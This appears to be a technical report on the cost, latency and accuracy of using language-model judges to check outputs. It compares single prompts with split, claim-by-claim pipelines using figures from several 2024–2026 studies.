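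List prices can also mislead. The same text makes about 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, so a 90% cut in the price per token is a cut of about 87% per page. Some vendors also charge more for long prompts. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, but twice that for prompts above 272,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Reading a 300,000-token file in one call therefore costs $6, while reading it in two halves costs $3. Haiku 5.5 becomes five times as expensive above 100,000 tokens. Splitting a very long document can thus save money even when the same model reads every part, but claims that depend on more than one part become harder to check.

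Actual bills differ more than list prices do. Rao and Callison-Burch had each judge make about 5,000 judgments, each on one text and one criterion. Jev cost $0.063 in total, while GPT-5.6 Luna cost 29 times as much (about $1.80), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 66 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 325 times (about $20). Luna's price per input token was only about five times Jev's, so much of the remaining gap must come from the explanations and reasoning that the LLM judges wrote. The LLM judges also reread the text for every criterion, but Rao and Callison-Burch note that this raises cost by far less than it raises the number of requests. That fits the formula if the texts are short, because output then makes up most of each call's cost.

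Larger models need more graphics memory when a developer runs them on local machines. *DTScribe* (Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes, 2026) lists the minimum for several open-weight models with compressed weights: about 3 GB for 3 billion parameters, 16 GB for 20 billion, 80 GB for 120 billion and 200 GB for 358 billion. The smallest runs on a laptop, but the largest needs a server.

### Caching and batching

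The example so far assumes full price each time a model reads the paper. With prompt caching, the vendor stores the processed text and charges less when a later call starts with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, and usually 0.1 times the normal price to read it back. Reading the paper n times then costs as much as 1.25 + 0.1 × (n − 1) normal reads. For four checks, that is 1.55 instead of 4. Storing the text for an hour costs twice the normal price, so it saves money only if the text is read back at least twice.

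Cached reads have become even cheaper and now cost 5% of the normal input price on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) reports a cut to the same level for Sonnet 5.5.

Caching also lowers the cost of the single prompt when there are several comments on one paper. The table below gives the cost of checking ten comments with four claims each, using GPT-5.4's prices and the multipliers of 1.25 and 0.1.

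| | Single prompt per comment | GPT-5.4 for every step | Jev as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $0.33 | $1.16 | $0.054 |
| Paper cached | $0.13 | $0.29 | $0.054 |

The pipeline that uses GPT-5.4 throughout saves the most because it rereads the most, but it still costs more than twice as much as the single prompts. The saving from using Jev shrinks from a factor of 6 to a factor of 2.4.

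Putting all ten comments into one prompt cuts the cost further because the model reads the paper only once. If it writes 500 tokens per comment, the whole check costs $0.10, and output now accounts for three-quarters of that. Shortening the verdicts to 100 tokens per comment lowers the cost to $0.041, which is less than the pipeline with Jev costs.

The pipeline can also batch its calls. One call can decompose all ten comments, and one request to Jev can check all 40 claims, for a total of $0.032. This is still the cheapest option, but only by about a fifth. A comparison that batches the pipeline's calls but sends the single prompt one comment at a time will exaggerate the saving. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Lail and Markham, for instance, request eight scores in one call and pay for the input once, so eight scores cost about five times as much as one.

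Vendors also use "batch" for requests that can wait. Anthropic halves its prices for these and lets customers combine the discount with caching. OpenAI takes 30% off some models if the customer allows two hours for a response, and 40% off for eight hours. These discounts apply to both designs, so they hardly change the cost ratio between them. However, a pipeline can't submit its checks until the decomposition comes back, so it may have to go through two of these waiting periods. That delay is acceptable for an audit of last month's support replies, but too long if a customer is waiting for the reply.

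### Fixed costs and the break-even point

A pipeline takes time to build. If F is the one-time cost, the number of items needed to recover it is

break-even = F / (cost per item before − cost per item after)

Suppose the pipeline with Jev takes 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, so F is $2,000. It saves $0.027 per comment compared with a single prompt to GPT-5.4, so it pays for itself after about 73,500 comments. If the developer could instead use a single prompt to GPT-6 Luna, even the leanest pipeline (Luna as decomposer and one request to Jev) would save only $0.0007 per comment and would break even after 2.8 million comments. If the single-prompt model's price falls after the pipeline is built, the break-even point also rises, because the pipeline saves less on every later item. A program judge costs almost nothing per item once the code is written, so it saves nearly the full price of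 a model call.

Papers mostly leave F out. Lail and Markham estimate costs from token counts, and Rao and Callison-Burch mostly from list prices. Neither estimate includes the time spent writing prompts or fixing failures. Fiter and colleagues describe some of this work for their system, which turns papers about digital twins (software models linked to a physical system by live data) into structured descriptions. They had to revise a prompt until early results were good enough, recover from network failures, stop parallel runs from locking each other out of a shared checking program, and track down missing runs. Some of this effort came from running the system about 3,000 times over five days for the experiment, so a deployed version would need less.

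Labelling is the other large fixed cost. When Fiter and colleagues measured how often their system recognised that a paper contained a given kind of information, three raters each checked five papers for 21 items, making 315 judgments for a small test set. Their kappa was 0.625, which counts as substantial agreement, but they still disagreed on some items. Error detection needs more labels because errors are rare. If 5% of outputs are faulty, a developer has to label about 2,000 to find 100 faulty ones. Both designs need this test set, but a pipeline also needs labels on individual claims if the developer wants to know which step failed.

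Human review can cost more than everything else. In the earlier example with a 5% base rate, the pipeline flagged 295 of 1,000 answers and the single prompt flagged about 88. If a person needs two minutes per flag at $30 an hour, each flag costs $1, so the pipeline adds about $207 in reviewing time. It saves $0.027 per answer in tokens, or $27 in total, which leaves it about $180 more expensive. The pipeline caught 46 of the 50 faulty answers, and the single prompt caught 40. On these numbers, the pipeline is worth using only if each of the six extra errors it caught would have cost the shop more than about $30.

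### Latency

Latency is the time from submitting the input to getting the verdict. Unlike the token count, which includes every call, it depends only on the slowest chain of calls that must wait for each other. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, and ignore the time it takes to read its input. The single prompt in the example writes 500 tokens, which takes 5 seconds. The pipeline takes 2 seconds to list the claims and 2 seconds for each of the four checks. The total is 4 seconds if the checks run in parallel and 10 seconds if they run one after another.

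A pipeline that runs its checks in parallel has to wait for the slowest one. If 5% of calls stall, 19% of comments with four claims will have at least one stalled check, as will 83% of answers with 35 claims. Parallel calls can also miss the discount for caching. The first call has to store the source before others can read it at the lower price, so if a pipeline sends all its checks at once, each may be billed at full price.

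The steps in a loop can't run in parallel. In *DTScribe*, one model extracts 21 characteristics from a paper, and GLM-4.7, a judge with 358 billion parameters, scores each from 1 to 5. Extractions that score below 4 go back for another attempt until all of them pass or the system reaches its retry limit. One retry therefore means four calls in sequence, while a version without the judge needs one. Fiter and colleagues advise against using the LLM judge, although the configuration with the most accurate extractions, about 99% on one of the five papers, included it.

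Fiter and colleagues do recommend a different loop, run for at least two rounds. After the extraction, a model writes a formal description of the digital twin, and a logic program checks it for errors such as references to components that don't exist. The model then repairs the lines the program marked. The repairs still take model calls, but finding the errors doesn't, and the program reports the exact line to fix.

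Decision models are fast as well as cheap. Jev finished the roughly 5,000 judgments by Rao and Callison-Burch in 29 seconds. GPT-5.6 Luna took 859 seconds, Gemini 950 and DeepSeek 6,298, even though the LLM judges ran more requests at once on most benchmarks. For the Decider, most of the wait came from the vendor's limit of 10 requests per second. A pipeline that makes five calls per item will reach such a limit sooner than a single prompt.

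Reasoning also slows a judge down. Willison's pelican took 7 seconds to generate at the lowest reasoning setting and more than 5 minutes at the highest. Franzen reports that Anthropic's Fast mode produces tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price. At the prices in the four-claim example, doubling the price of the single prompt would add $0.033 per comment, while doubling the price of only the decomposition call would add $0.004.

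## With the same model, is a split check more accurate than a single prompt?

A fair test of splitting uses the same model for both designs, since a pipeline could otherwise win just by having a stronger model. Studies that do this disagree. A RAND report found that one prompt with the full rubric was usually the most accurate, while studies of legal answers and summaries found that narrow questions followed human ratings more closely than a single overall score. However, the studies differ in what they split and in what they count as a right answer.

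### One rubric or many small questions

In the RAND report, Dev and colleagues compared the single rubric with four alternatives. One used a separate call for each required item, and another used a tree of weighted subcriteria. The other two kept a single prompt but had software rewrite it. In metaprompting, a model redrafts the rubric. DSPy, a prompt optimiser, searches for the wording that gives the smallest error on practice data.

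The test used four sets of answers that experts had marked:

- HarmBench has 596 replies to harmful requests. Three people judged whether each model had complied, and their judgments add up to a mark from 0 to 3.
- PERSUADE has 235 school essays with marks from 1 to 6.
- BioTAQ has 48 answers about laboratory biology, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required points.
- TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, with marks from 0 to 6.

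The table gives the mean absolute error as a share of the scale, so an error of 0.1 on HarmBench is 0.3 of a point. Each cell lists the error for the single rubric first, then for the split version. Dev and colleagues used the tree on the first two sets and one call per item on the other two.

| Judge | HarmBench: rubric / tree | PERSUADE: rubric / tree | BioTAQ: rubric / items | TwistDNA: rubric / items |
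|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 / 0.235 | 0.134 / 0.136 | 0.120 / 0.144 | 0.038 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 / 0.196 | 0.119 / 0.155 | 0.131 / 0.146 | 0.045 / 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 / 0.218 | 0.128 / 0.142 | 0.152 / 0.136 | 0.041 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 / 0.251 | 0.129 / 0.167 | 0.175 / 0.148 | 0.105 / 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 / 0.387 | 0.136 / 0.180 | 0.263 / 0.155 | 0.060 / 0.081 |

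The tree had the larger error in all ten comparisons. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.235, and the 95% intervals don't overlap for any of the five models, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance. The tree probably did worse there because the correct HarmBench score depends only on whether the model did the harmful thing, while the tree scores nine subcriteria. A weighted sum of nine scores can easily land in the middle of the scale when the correct score is at one end.

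The tree's weights may also help explain why it did worse. Dev and colleagues tuned them on 85 synthetic answers, which GPT-4.1 wrote and another model checked, and they think the method overfitted to those answers. Metaprompting and DSPy also did badly on HarmBench with some models. For example, DSPy raised GPT-4.1's error to 0.469, although it left GPT-4.1 mini's almost unchanged. The tree, metaprompting and DSPy all replaced or reworded the rubric the experts had used, while the single-rubric prompt kept it, so some of the single rubric's advantage may come from using the experts' wording.

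One call per item is a cleaner test of splitting because it keeps the original items. On BioTAQ, the three cheaper models did better with separate calls and the two larger ones did slightly worse. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement stands out in a sample of 48 answers. Its error fell from 0.263 (interval 0.207–0.323) to 0.155 (0.109–0.208). These intervals barely overlap, while those of the other models overlap widely. Three research assistants with little training in biology had an error of 0.187, which is lower than Haiku's with the single rubric but higher than Haiku's with separate calls.

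Separate calls also made the choice of model much less important. The five models' errors on BioTAQ ranged from 0.120 to 0.263 with the single rubric, but only from 0.136 to 0.155 with one call per item. GPT-4.1 with a single rubric still had the lowest error, but a developer who can only afford a small model could get fairly close to it by splitting the list.

On TwistDNA, by contrast, separate calls raised the error for every model, including the small ones. So splitting doesn't help a weak model on every task that comes with a list of items. TwistDNA's logs can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and judging agents step by step has its own problems, which a later section covers.

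Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. They tested models from 2024 and 2025 and left out reasoning models because of the cost, the delay and the difficulty of reproducing results. A reasoning model can work through a list of items before it answers, so it might gain much less from separate calls than Haiku did.

### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

A split check can start from the output or from the material the output should match. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared the two. The judge reads a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labels the candidate "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". A candidate that is correct but leaves out part of the reference is only partially supported. Zhang tested four prompts, each of which takes a single call:

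- The holistic prompt gives a rubric that includes correctness and completeness, and tells the judge not to list claims.
- The answer-splitting prompt has the judge list the candidate's claims and look for each one in the reference.
- The reference-splitting prompt has the judge list the reference's claims and look for each one in the candidate.
- The two-way prompt asks for both lists.

One of the questions concerns the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The reference covers both its passage by Congress and its ratification, but the candidate gives only the ratification date, 6 December 1865. Splitting the candidate produces one claim, which the reference supports, so the judge finds no failed claim. Splitting the reference produces at least two claims, and the judge finds that one of them is missing from the candidate.

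Zhang tested this on three sets of 200 questions, with two candidates per question. One set, ASQA, contains ambiguous questions with several correct answers. For each question, one candidate was a copy of the reference and the other contained only half of the correct answers. The table shows the share of the 400 candidates that each judge labelled correctly.

| Judge | Answer split | Holistic | Reference split | Both split |
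|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | not run | not run |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

Splitting the answer into claims scored 7 to 16 points lower than the holistic prompt and used more tokens. Splitting the reference instead scored 12.5 to 21 points higher than the holistic prompt and used 28–29% more tokens. Nearly all of the difference came from incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of them when it split the answer, about 47% with the holistic prompt and 87% when it split the reference. A list of an answer's claims can't show what the answer leaves out. Listing the claims in both did worse than listing only those in the reference, so adding the answer's claims seems to have made the check less accurate.

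The prompts also differ in how they treat completeness. The holistic prompt mentions it and has an output field for missing points, while the main answer-splitting prompt does neither. Zhang checked whether this explains the gap. On a sample of 50 candidates, Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with the answer split after Zhang added an explicit request for completeness, compared with 88–94% for three versions of the holistic prompt. In another check, Zhang kept the holistic instructions but made the judge fill in the fields of the answer-splitting prompt. Opus 4.6 scored 80% and GPT-4.1 scored 62%, close to their 78% and 58% with the full answer-splitting prompt. On this small sample, most of the loss appeared when the judge had to report its findings as a list of the candidate's claims.

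All four prompts also ask for the verdict before the lists. A model that follows this order can't use its written list to reach its verdict unless it reasons beforehand. The large gain from splitting the reference may therefore come mainly from the instruction to look for missing content. A prompt that asks for the list first could give different results.

The differences were smaller on the other two sets. QAMPARI's questions have long lists as answers, and again half of the candidates contained only half of the list. The holistic prompt was right at least 99% of the time. Splitting the reference was no more accurate and used 63–69% more tokens, while splitting the answer was 2 to 7 points less accurate. A list missing half its entries is probably easy to spot without a special method.

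On TruthfulQA, by contrast, splitting the answer was more accurate than the holistic prompt with all four judges, clearly so with Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy was 96–98% with splitting and 93–97% with the holistic prompt, and splitting used slightly fewer tokens. The wrong candidates in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions, which contradict the reference instead of leaving something out. Zhang suggests that going through the claims one by one helps a judge notice a contradiction.

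These results depend on counting an omission as an error. Zhang also labelled 60 of the candidates by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers that were labelled incomplete in the benchmark, because everything in them was true. Under these looser labels, the order reversed for all three judges. Splitting the answer got 54 or 55 of the 60 right, the holistic prompt 52 or 53, and splitting the reference 50 to 52. Neighbouring designs differ by only one or two answers, and the labels come from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. Still, the looser labels explain the reversal, since a judge that is good at finding omissions is marked wrong for flagging them when they don't count as errors.

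Splitting the reference can also cause many false alarms. Zhang had Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 answer 50 ASQA questions in their own words and treated all 100 answers as complete. The reference-splitting judges accepted only 16–38% of them. Nobody checked the answers against the reference, and some probably left something out. But a shop that compared each support reply with its whole refund policy would also get false alarms, because a good reply leaves out most of the policy.

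Zhang tested only single calls. In a pipeline that sends each claim to a separate verifier, no verifier receives the whole answer, so the pipeline would presumably miss omissions too unless it had a step to check for them.

### Where narrow questions did better

Splitting has its best result in law. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, built DeCE, a system that compares a model's answer to a legal question with one written by attorneys. DeCE makes two lists. It splits the model's answer into statements and checks each against the attorneys' answer, which gives precision. It then turns the required part of the attorneys' answer into criteria and checks whether the model's answer meets each one, which gives recall. In the paper's example, the attorneys' answer supports 4 of 6 statements and the model's answer meets 3 of 4 criteria, so precision is 0.67 and recall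 is 0.75. DeCE combines the two into an F2 score, which gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall) = 0.73

Experts marked 100 answers that five models gave to 20 questions. DeCE's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the experts' marks. A judge that gave each answer a single mark from 0 to 4 had a correlation of only 0.35, although it used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also saw the attorneys' answer.

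That gap probably overstates the benefit of splitting. The experts' scores were F2 scores too, calculated from their own judgments of precision and recall, so the comparison measured how well a single overall mark predicts a split one. The judge also gave the top mark to 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 61% of DeepSeek-R1's, so it couldn't rank the answers within those groups. Only one expert marked each answer, so the experts' consistency is unknown.

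Splitting answers into claims was also not enough to get a high score. RAGChecker, an earlier method that splits both answers into claims and treats them all alike, reached 0.38 in the same test. DeCE seems to do better because the attorneys separated what an answer must contain from what is merely helpful. This fits Zhang's finding that a list taken from the reference is the useful one. But DeCE needs someone to write a reference answer for every question. There is little work after that, since a model extracted 979 criteria from 224 attorney answers and experts changed only about 12% of the criteria. Yu and colleagues suggest that DeCE would also work in medicine, but they tested it only on law.

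A yes-or-no checklist splits the grading standard into questions, rather than splitting the answer into parts. In *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), people write the initial questions, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?", and GPT-4o adds variations and removes duplicates. A judge then answers about 25 questions for each quality, such as fluency or coherence, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

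They compared this with G-Eval, the single-prompt method that rates each quality from 1 to 5, using twelve judges. On a set of 1,600 summaries, every judge's rank correlation with human ratings rose, and the average rose from 0.40 to 0.48. On a set of chat replies, ten of the twelve improved. The gains varied a lot:

| Judge | Summaries: G-Eval / CheckEval | Chat replies: G-Eval / CheckEval |
|---|---|---|
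| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.59 / 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.64 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Mistral Small (22B) | 0.18 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 / 0.41 | 0.11 / 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.48 |

Judges that did poorly with G-Eval gained the most from splitting the check, and they weren't always small. GPT-4o gained 0.18 on the summaries, while Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing. As in the RAND results on biology, splitting narrowed the differences between models. Chance-corrected agreement on the summaries also rose, from 0.09 to 0.48 among all twelve judges and from 0.05 to 0.67 among the three largest open models, but it reached only 0.24 among the three smallest.

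The version of G-Eval in this test was a fairly weak baseline. It wrote a single number with no reasoning, and Lee and colleagues seem to have left out the averaging over possible scores that gives G-Eval its finer scale. A score from 1 to 5 produces many ties, while 25 yes-or-no answers allow 26 different scores. The finer scale alone could raise a rank correlation somewhat.

CheckEval is also close to a single prompt, because the judge answers many questions in one call, grouped by topic. In a pilot, Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable difference when they asked each question separately, so the benefit came from the questions and not from extra calls. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about research papers, did find that separate scoring helped. When GLM-4-Plus scored several qualities together, one odd score could affect the others, and scoring each quality by itself reduced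 this. Rao and Callison-Burch make a similar comparison for decision models, which is discussed later with cascades.

In *Ask, Don't Judge*, Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026) introduce BinEval, which goes further than CheckEval by having a model write the questions from the task prompt. Another model call then answers each question independently. BinEval matched or beat G-Eval on the same two sets and on a third that tests whether summaries are factually consistent with their source. Its results were especially strong on factual consistency, the quality closest to error detection.

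*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve a judge's verdicts. The items that made results worse often resembled ones people had written, so a developer can't easily spot the bad items by reading them.

### Correlation and error can disagree

The studies of DeCE and CheckEval measured correlation, while Dev and colleagues measured the size of the error. These measures can rank the same judges differently. Suppose four answers deserve marks of 0, 0, 3 and 3. A split judge gives them 1, 1, 2 and 2, and a single-prompt judge gives them 0, 0, 3 and 0. The split judge's marks have a correlation of 1 with the correct marks but are off by 1 point on average. The single-prompt judge's marks have a lower correlation, 0.58, but are off by 0.75 points on average.

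Adding up many small scores tends to keep answers in the right order but pull extreme marks towards the middle, as in the split judge's marks. If the tree did this on HarmBench, its results may be less bad than its error suggests. A developer who only wants to flag faulty answers could flag every answer with a mark below 1.5. The split judge would then be right about all four answers, while the single-prompt judge would flag one good answer.

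But the developer needs labelled examples from the real task to choose that threshold. Dev and colleagues had only synthetic examples for tuning the tree, which may be why it didn't work. Neither correlation nor mean error shows how many false alarms and misses a judge would produce at a given threshold, so none of these studies shows whether a split check detects errors more accurately than a single prompt.

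### When the evidence points both ways

Splitting might help when a judge finds the right evidence and then ignores it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied this in fact-checking. The judge reads a claim with its evidence and answers whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. For the claim "face masks cause hypoxia", the evidence refutes the claim for healthy people but includes a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, although the benchmark's label is "conflicting".

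Xu gave 150 such claims to four newer judges, which picked one side in 21% (Mistral Small 4) to 48% (gpt-oss-120b) of cases. Two of the judges could often identify the conflict when Xu asked, in a fresh conversation, only whether the evidence contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Both had to quote a passage for each side. On claims where they had correctly picked a side, they answered yes at most 12% of the time. For the other two judges, the follow-up question was too unreliable to show what they had detected.

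Xu therefore split the check into two calls. In the first, the judge lists the evidence for and against the claim. In the second, it receives the claim, the evidence and its own list, and gives a verdict under the same instructions as before. The table counts the conflicting claims on which each judge picked a side. The last column shows how many more one-sided claims, out of about 100, the judge wrongly called "conflicting" after the split.

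| Judge | Picked a side: one call | Picked a side: two calls | Errors corrected | Change in false "conflicting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 24 | +11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 20 | +3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 30 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 14 | −5 |

Splitting corrected about half of the errors, but it also introduced new ones. With the split check, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly picked a side on 27 conflicting claims, down from 44. It corrected 24 of the original errors, so it must have made at least 7 new ones on claims it had previously got right. It also became more likely to call any claim conflicting, and wrongly did so on 11 more one-sided claims. For Mistral Small 4, the new errors outnumbered the corrected ones, although the overall change could be due to chance. The clearest improvement was with gpt-oss-120b, which made 14 fewer errors on the conflicting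 claims with no measurable increase in errors on the others.

The second call's verdict often didn't reflect the evidence listed by the first. In 18 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 27 remaining errors, its own list contained evidence for the other side. A fixed rule always uses the list, but the rule that Xu tested was much too strict. A model split each claim into parts and labelled the evidence for each part, and the rule turned those labels into a verdict. This was right on 39% of one-sided claims, compared with 78% for the panel of three models, because the rule didn't account for which parts mattered to the claim.

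Better instructions in the single prompt had a larger effect than splitting. Xu's standard prompt explains when to answer "conflicting", tells the judge not to reduce a mixed case to "refutes" and gives three examples. With a bare prompt that only named and briefly glossed the four labels, the judges picked a side on 59–64% of the conflicting claims. Depending on the judge, the full instructions removed 23 to 57 of these errors, and splitting then removed at most 17 more. The instructions had an advantage in this comparison because they were applied first, and splitting could only correct the errors that remained. But the instructions need no extra call. Like splitting, they also made each judge wrongly call more one-sided claims "conflicting", by 2 to 15 out of roughly 100. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the instructions removed 51 errors and added 9 false "conflicting" verdicts, while splitting removed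 17 and added 11.

Xu turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, so the results may not hold for judges that reason at length before answering. The labels are also uncertain. When two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims, they chose the same label for only 10.

### Task features that go with each result

Whether splitting helps depends most clearly on the kind of error. When a wrong output contradicts the evidence, as the TruthfulQA misconceptions do, checking its claims one by one is about as accurate as a holistic prompt or slightly more accurate. When the error is an omission, splitting the output makes the check less accurate. Splitting the reference makes it more accurate, provided that everything in the reference belongs in the output. The legal criteria in DeCE meet that condition because attorneys had marked what was required. A long refund policy doesn't meet it, so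 the shop would first need to list what each type of reply must mention.

Splitting works well for long lists of separate, objective items, especially when the judge performs poorly on the whole list at once. The best example is Claude 3.5 Haiku on the biology answers. Quality ratings with vague criteria also tend to benefit from narrower questions, but CheckEval got that benefit with many questions in one call, so a developer can try a checklist in a single prompt before paying for separate calls. When the verdict depends on one question, as on HarmBench, extra criteria mostly add irrelevant points that can skew it.

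Splitting a check works badly when an error is visible only in the whole output. *SESSE* (2026) tested a pipeline that writes sub-questions based on a judge's past mistakes and uses the answers to decide which of two outputs is better. For capable judges, its accuracy was not significantly different from that of a single prompt with step-by-step reasoning. It was less accurate mainly on reasoning and code, because the judge couldn't tell from sub-questions whether a program compiles or a derivation is correct. With ten votes per question, the pipeline needed about 282 calls per comparison. Capable judges did equally well with two votes, which would still take about 56 calls, compared with one for the single prompt.

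## How do pipelines lose information between steps?

A pipeline loses information when one step leaves out a detail that a later step needs. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, and a pipeline checks the shop's replies in two steps. One model summarises a kettle order as "bought 12 March, returned 20 April", and a second model judges the refund from that summary alone. It counts 39 days and marks the refund as an error. But the kettle arrived on 25 March, so the customer returned it after 26 days and the refund was correct. A larger second model wouldn't help, because the delivery date isn't in its input. A single-prompt judge would have the date in its input, though it might still overlook it.

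### An experiment on maths problems

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy pipelines lose this way. It tested models on answering maths questions, not on finding errors.

Bu and colleagues' main pipeline has four steps, each a single model call. The first step lists the quantities in the problem and what has to be found, and the later steps work towards the answer. In the strict version, each later step receives only the previous step's output, while in the full version it also receives the original problem. The model, the steps, their prompts and the limit on output length stay the same, so the difference in accuracy is due to hiding the problem. They ran this comparison on 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, using 200 problems from each of two benchmarks, GSM-Hard and MATH-500.

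The largest loss was 40.5 percentage points on MATH-500, where gemma-3-12B solved 55.5% of the problems in the full version and 15.0% in the strict version. It solved 79.5% with one ordinary call and no pipeline. Of the 20 models compared on each benchmark, 17 had a loss clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. Newer models also lost accuracy. Gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of MATH-500 in one call, but hiding the problem lowered its pipeline's accuracy by 37 points.

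Showing the problem again makes the prompts longer, which might itself help. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced all but at most one of the problem's words with blanks and kept the layout. This placebo, which they ran only on GSM-Hard, added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did, but the accuracy of three models fell by 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 points. Showing half of the problem's words also recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and showing three-quarters recovered 15–40% of it.

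Bu and colleagues found that the wording of a single instruction in a three-step pipeline greatly affected how many points gemma-3-12B lost on MATH-500. They varied what one step had to pass on and whether it wrote prose or a list. The table shows the loss for each version.

| The step passes on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, the question and "every relationship stated between them" | 4.5 | 7.0 |
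| Quantities and the question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

A list caused a loss of 36.5 points, which fell to 7.0 when the instruction asked for the relationships. Asking for them also reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. The phrase "numerical quantities" in the instruction caused some of the 36.5-point loss. When Bu and colleagues reworded the pipeline without mathematical vocabulary, the loss shrank by 11.5 to 35 points, depending on the model. A step instructed to list numbers probably omits everything else, and many MATH-500 problems can't be solved from their numbers alone.

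If only one step can see the original problem again, it should be the step after the one that loses information. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline whose second step condenses the problem and whose third step solves it. Showing the problem to the third step worked better than showing it to the second for all seven models on both benchmarks. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing the problem to every step raised accuracy by 25 points, and showing it only to the third step raised accuracy by 23.5. Showing it only to the second step lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and it lowered accuracy on MATH-500 for the other six models too. This is probably because the second step still condenses what it reads, so the third step still doesn't get the missing details.

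Before running two new pipelines, Bu and colleagues also registered a rule for predicting which step would lose accuracy: a step that receives a condensed message does if it may only write down an expression, but not if it may reason through the problem again. Three of the four deciding predictions were wrong, and the fourth couldn't be scored. In one of the new pipelines, the step that was free to reason lost more accuracy than the restricted step for all four models (46 points against 9 for gemma-3-12B), because reasoning can't restore a missing fact. Developers therefore can't tell from the prompts alone which step needs the source, and have to test the steps one at a time.

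Even when every step could see the problem, the four-step pipeline was on average 12 points less accurate than a single call, and it was more accurate in only 17 of 104 comparisons. Showing the problem at every step typically closed about 63% of the gap between the strict pipeline and the single call. Some single calls ran out of tokens before they finished, so the true gap may be larger.

### From solving to checking

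The mechanism must also apply to error checking, because a verifier can't use a fact it doesn't receive, but the size of the loss may differ. A maths answer usually depends on every quantity in the problem, while a verifier may need only one sentence of a policy. Many checking pipelines also show every verifier the source, as the full version does, but those verifiers don't see the rest of the output they are checking.

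Limited evidence suggests that the loss is smaller outside mathematics. Bu and colleagues compared MATH-500 with LastLetter, a simple word task, and found a smaller loss on LastLetter in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models. They also cite a 2023 question-answering experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in which a model averaged 85.6% when it answered its sub-questions in one context and 81.8% when it answered each in a fresh context.

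False alarms add up when an answer passes only if all its claims do. If missing context alone made a verifier reject 5% of true claims, independently of each other, the pipeline would flag about 40% of correct answers that contain ten claims.

The closest match to the maths result is in fact-checking, where *The Warrant Gap* tested a pipeline that breaks a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks for evidence for each part. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on FEVER, a set of short claims, fell from 88.7% with a direct prompt to 61.1% with the pipeline. Adding a step that checked the evidence against the whole claim raised it to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where splitting the claim had lowered accuracy, this step recovered 53% of the loss, close to the 63% in the maths experiment.

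The fixed list of six questions caused most of the loss in accuracy. When *The Warrant Gap* let the model split each claim into as many facts as it contained, accuracy was higher than with the direct prompt in six of twelve combinations and lower in the other six, by at most 7.4 points. Rechecking against the whole claim then raised accuracy in nine of the twelve. But it also made the models approve more claims, and in eleven of the twelve combinations, a smaller share of the approvals cited evidence that established the claim.

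### Claims stripped of context

A claim's meaning can change when a pipeline extracts it from its sentence. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of John Smith arguing for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. A decomposer might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations". If Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, a verifier that searches the web may find that and reject the claim, even though the original sentence was true.

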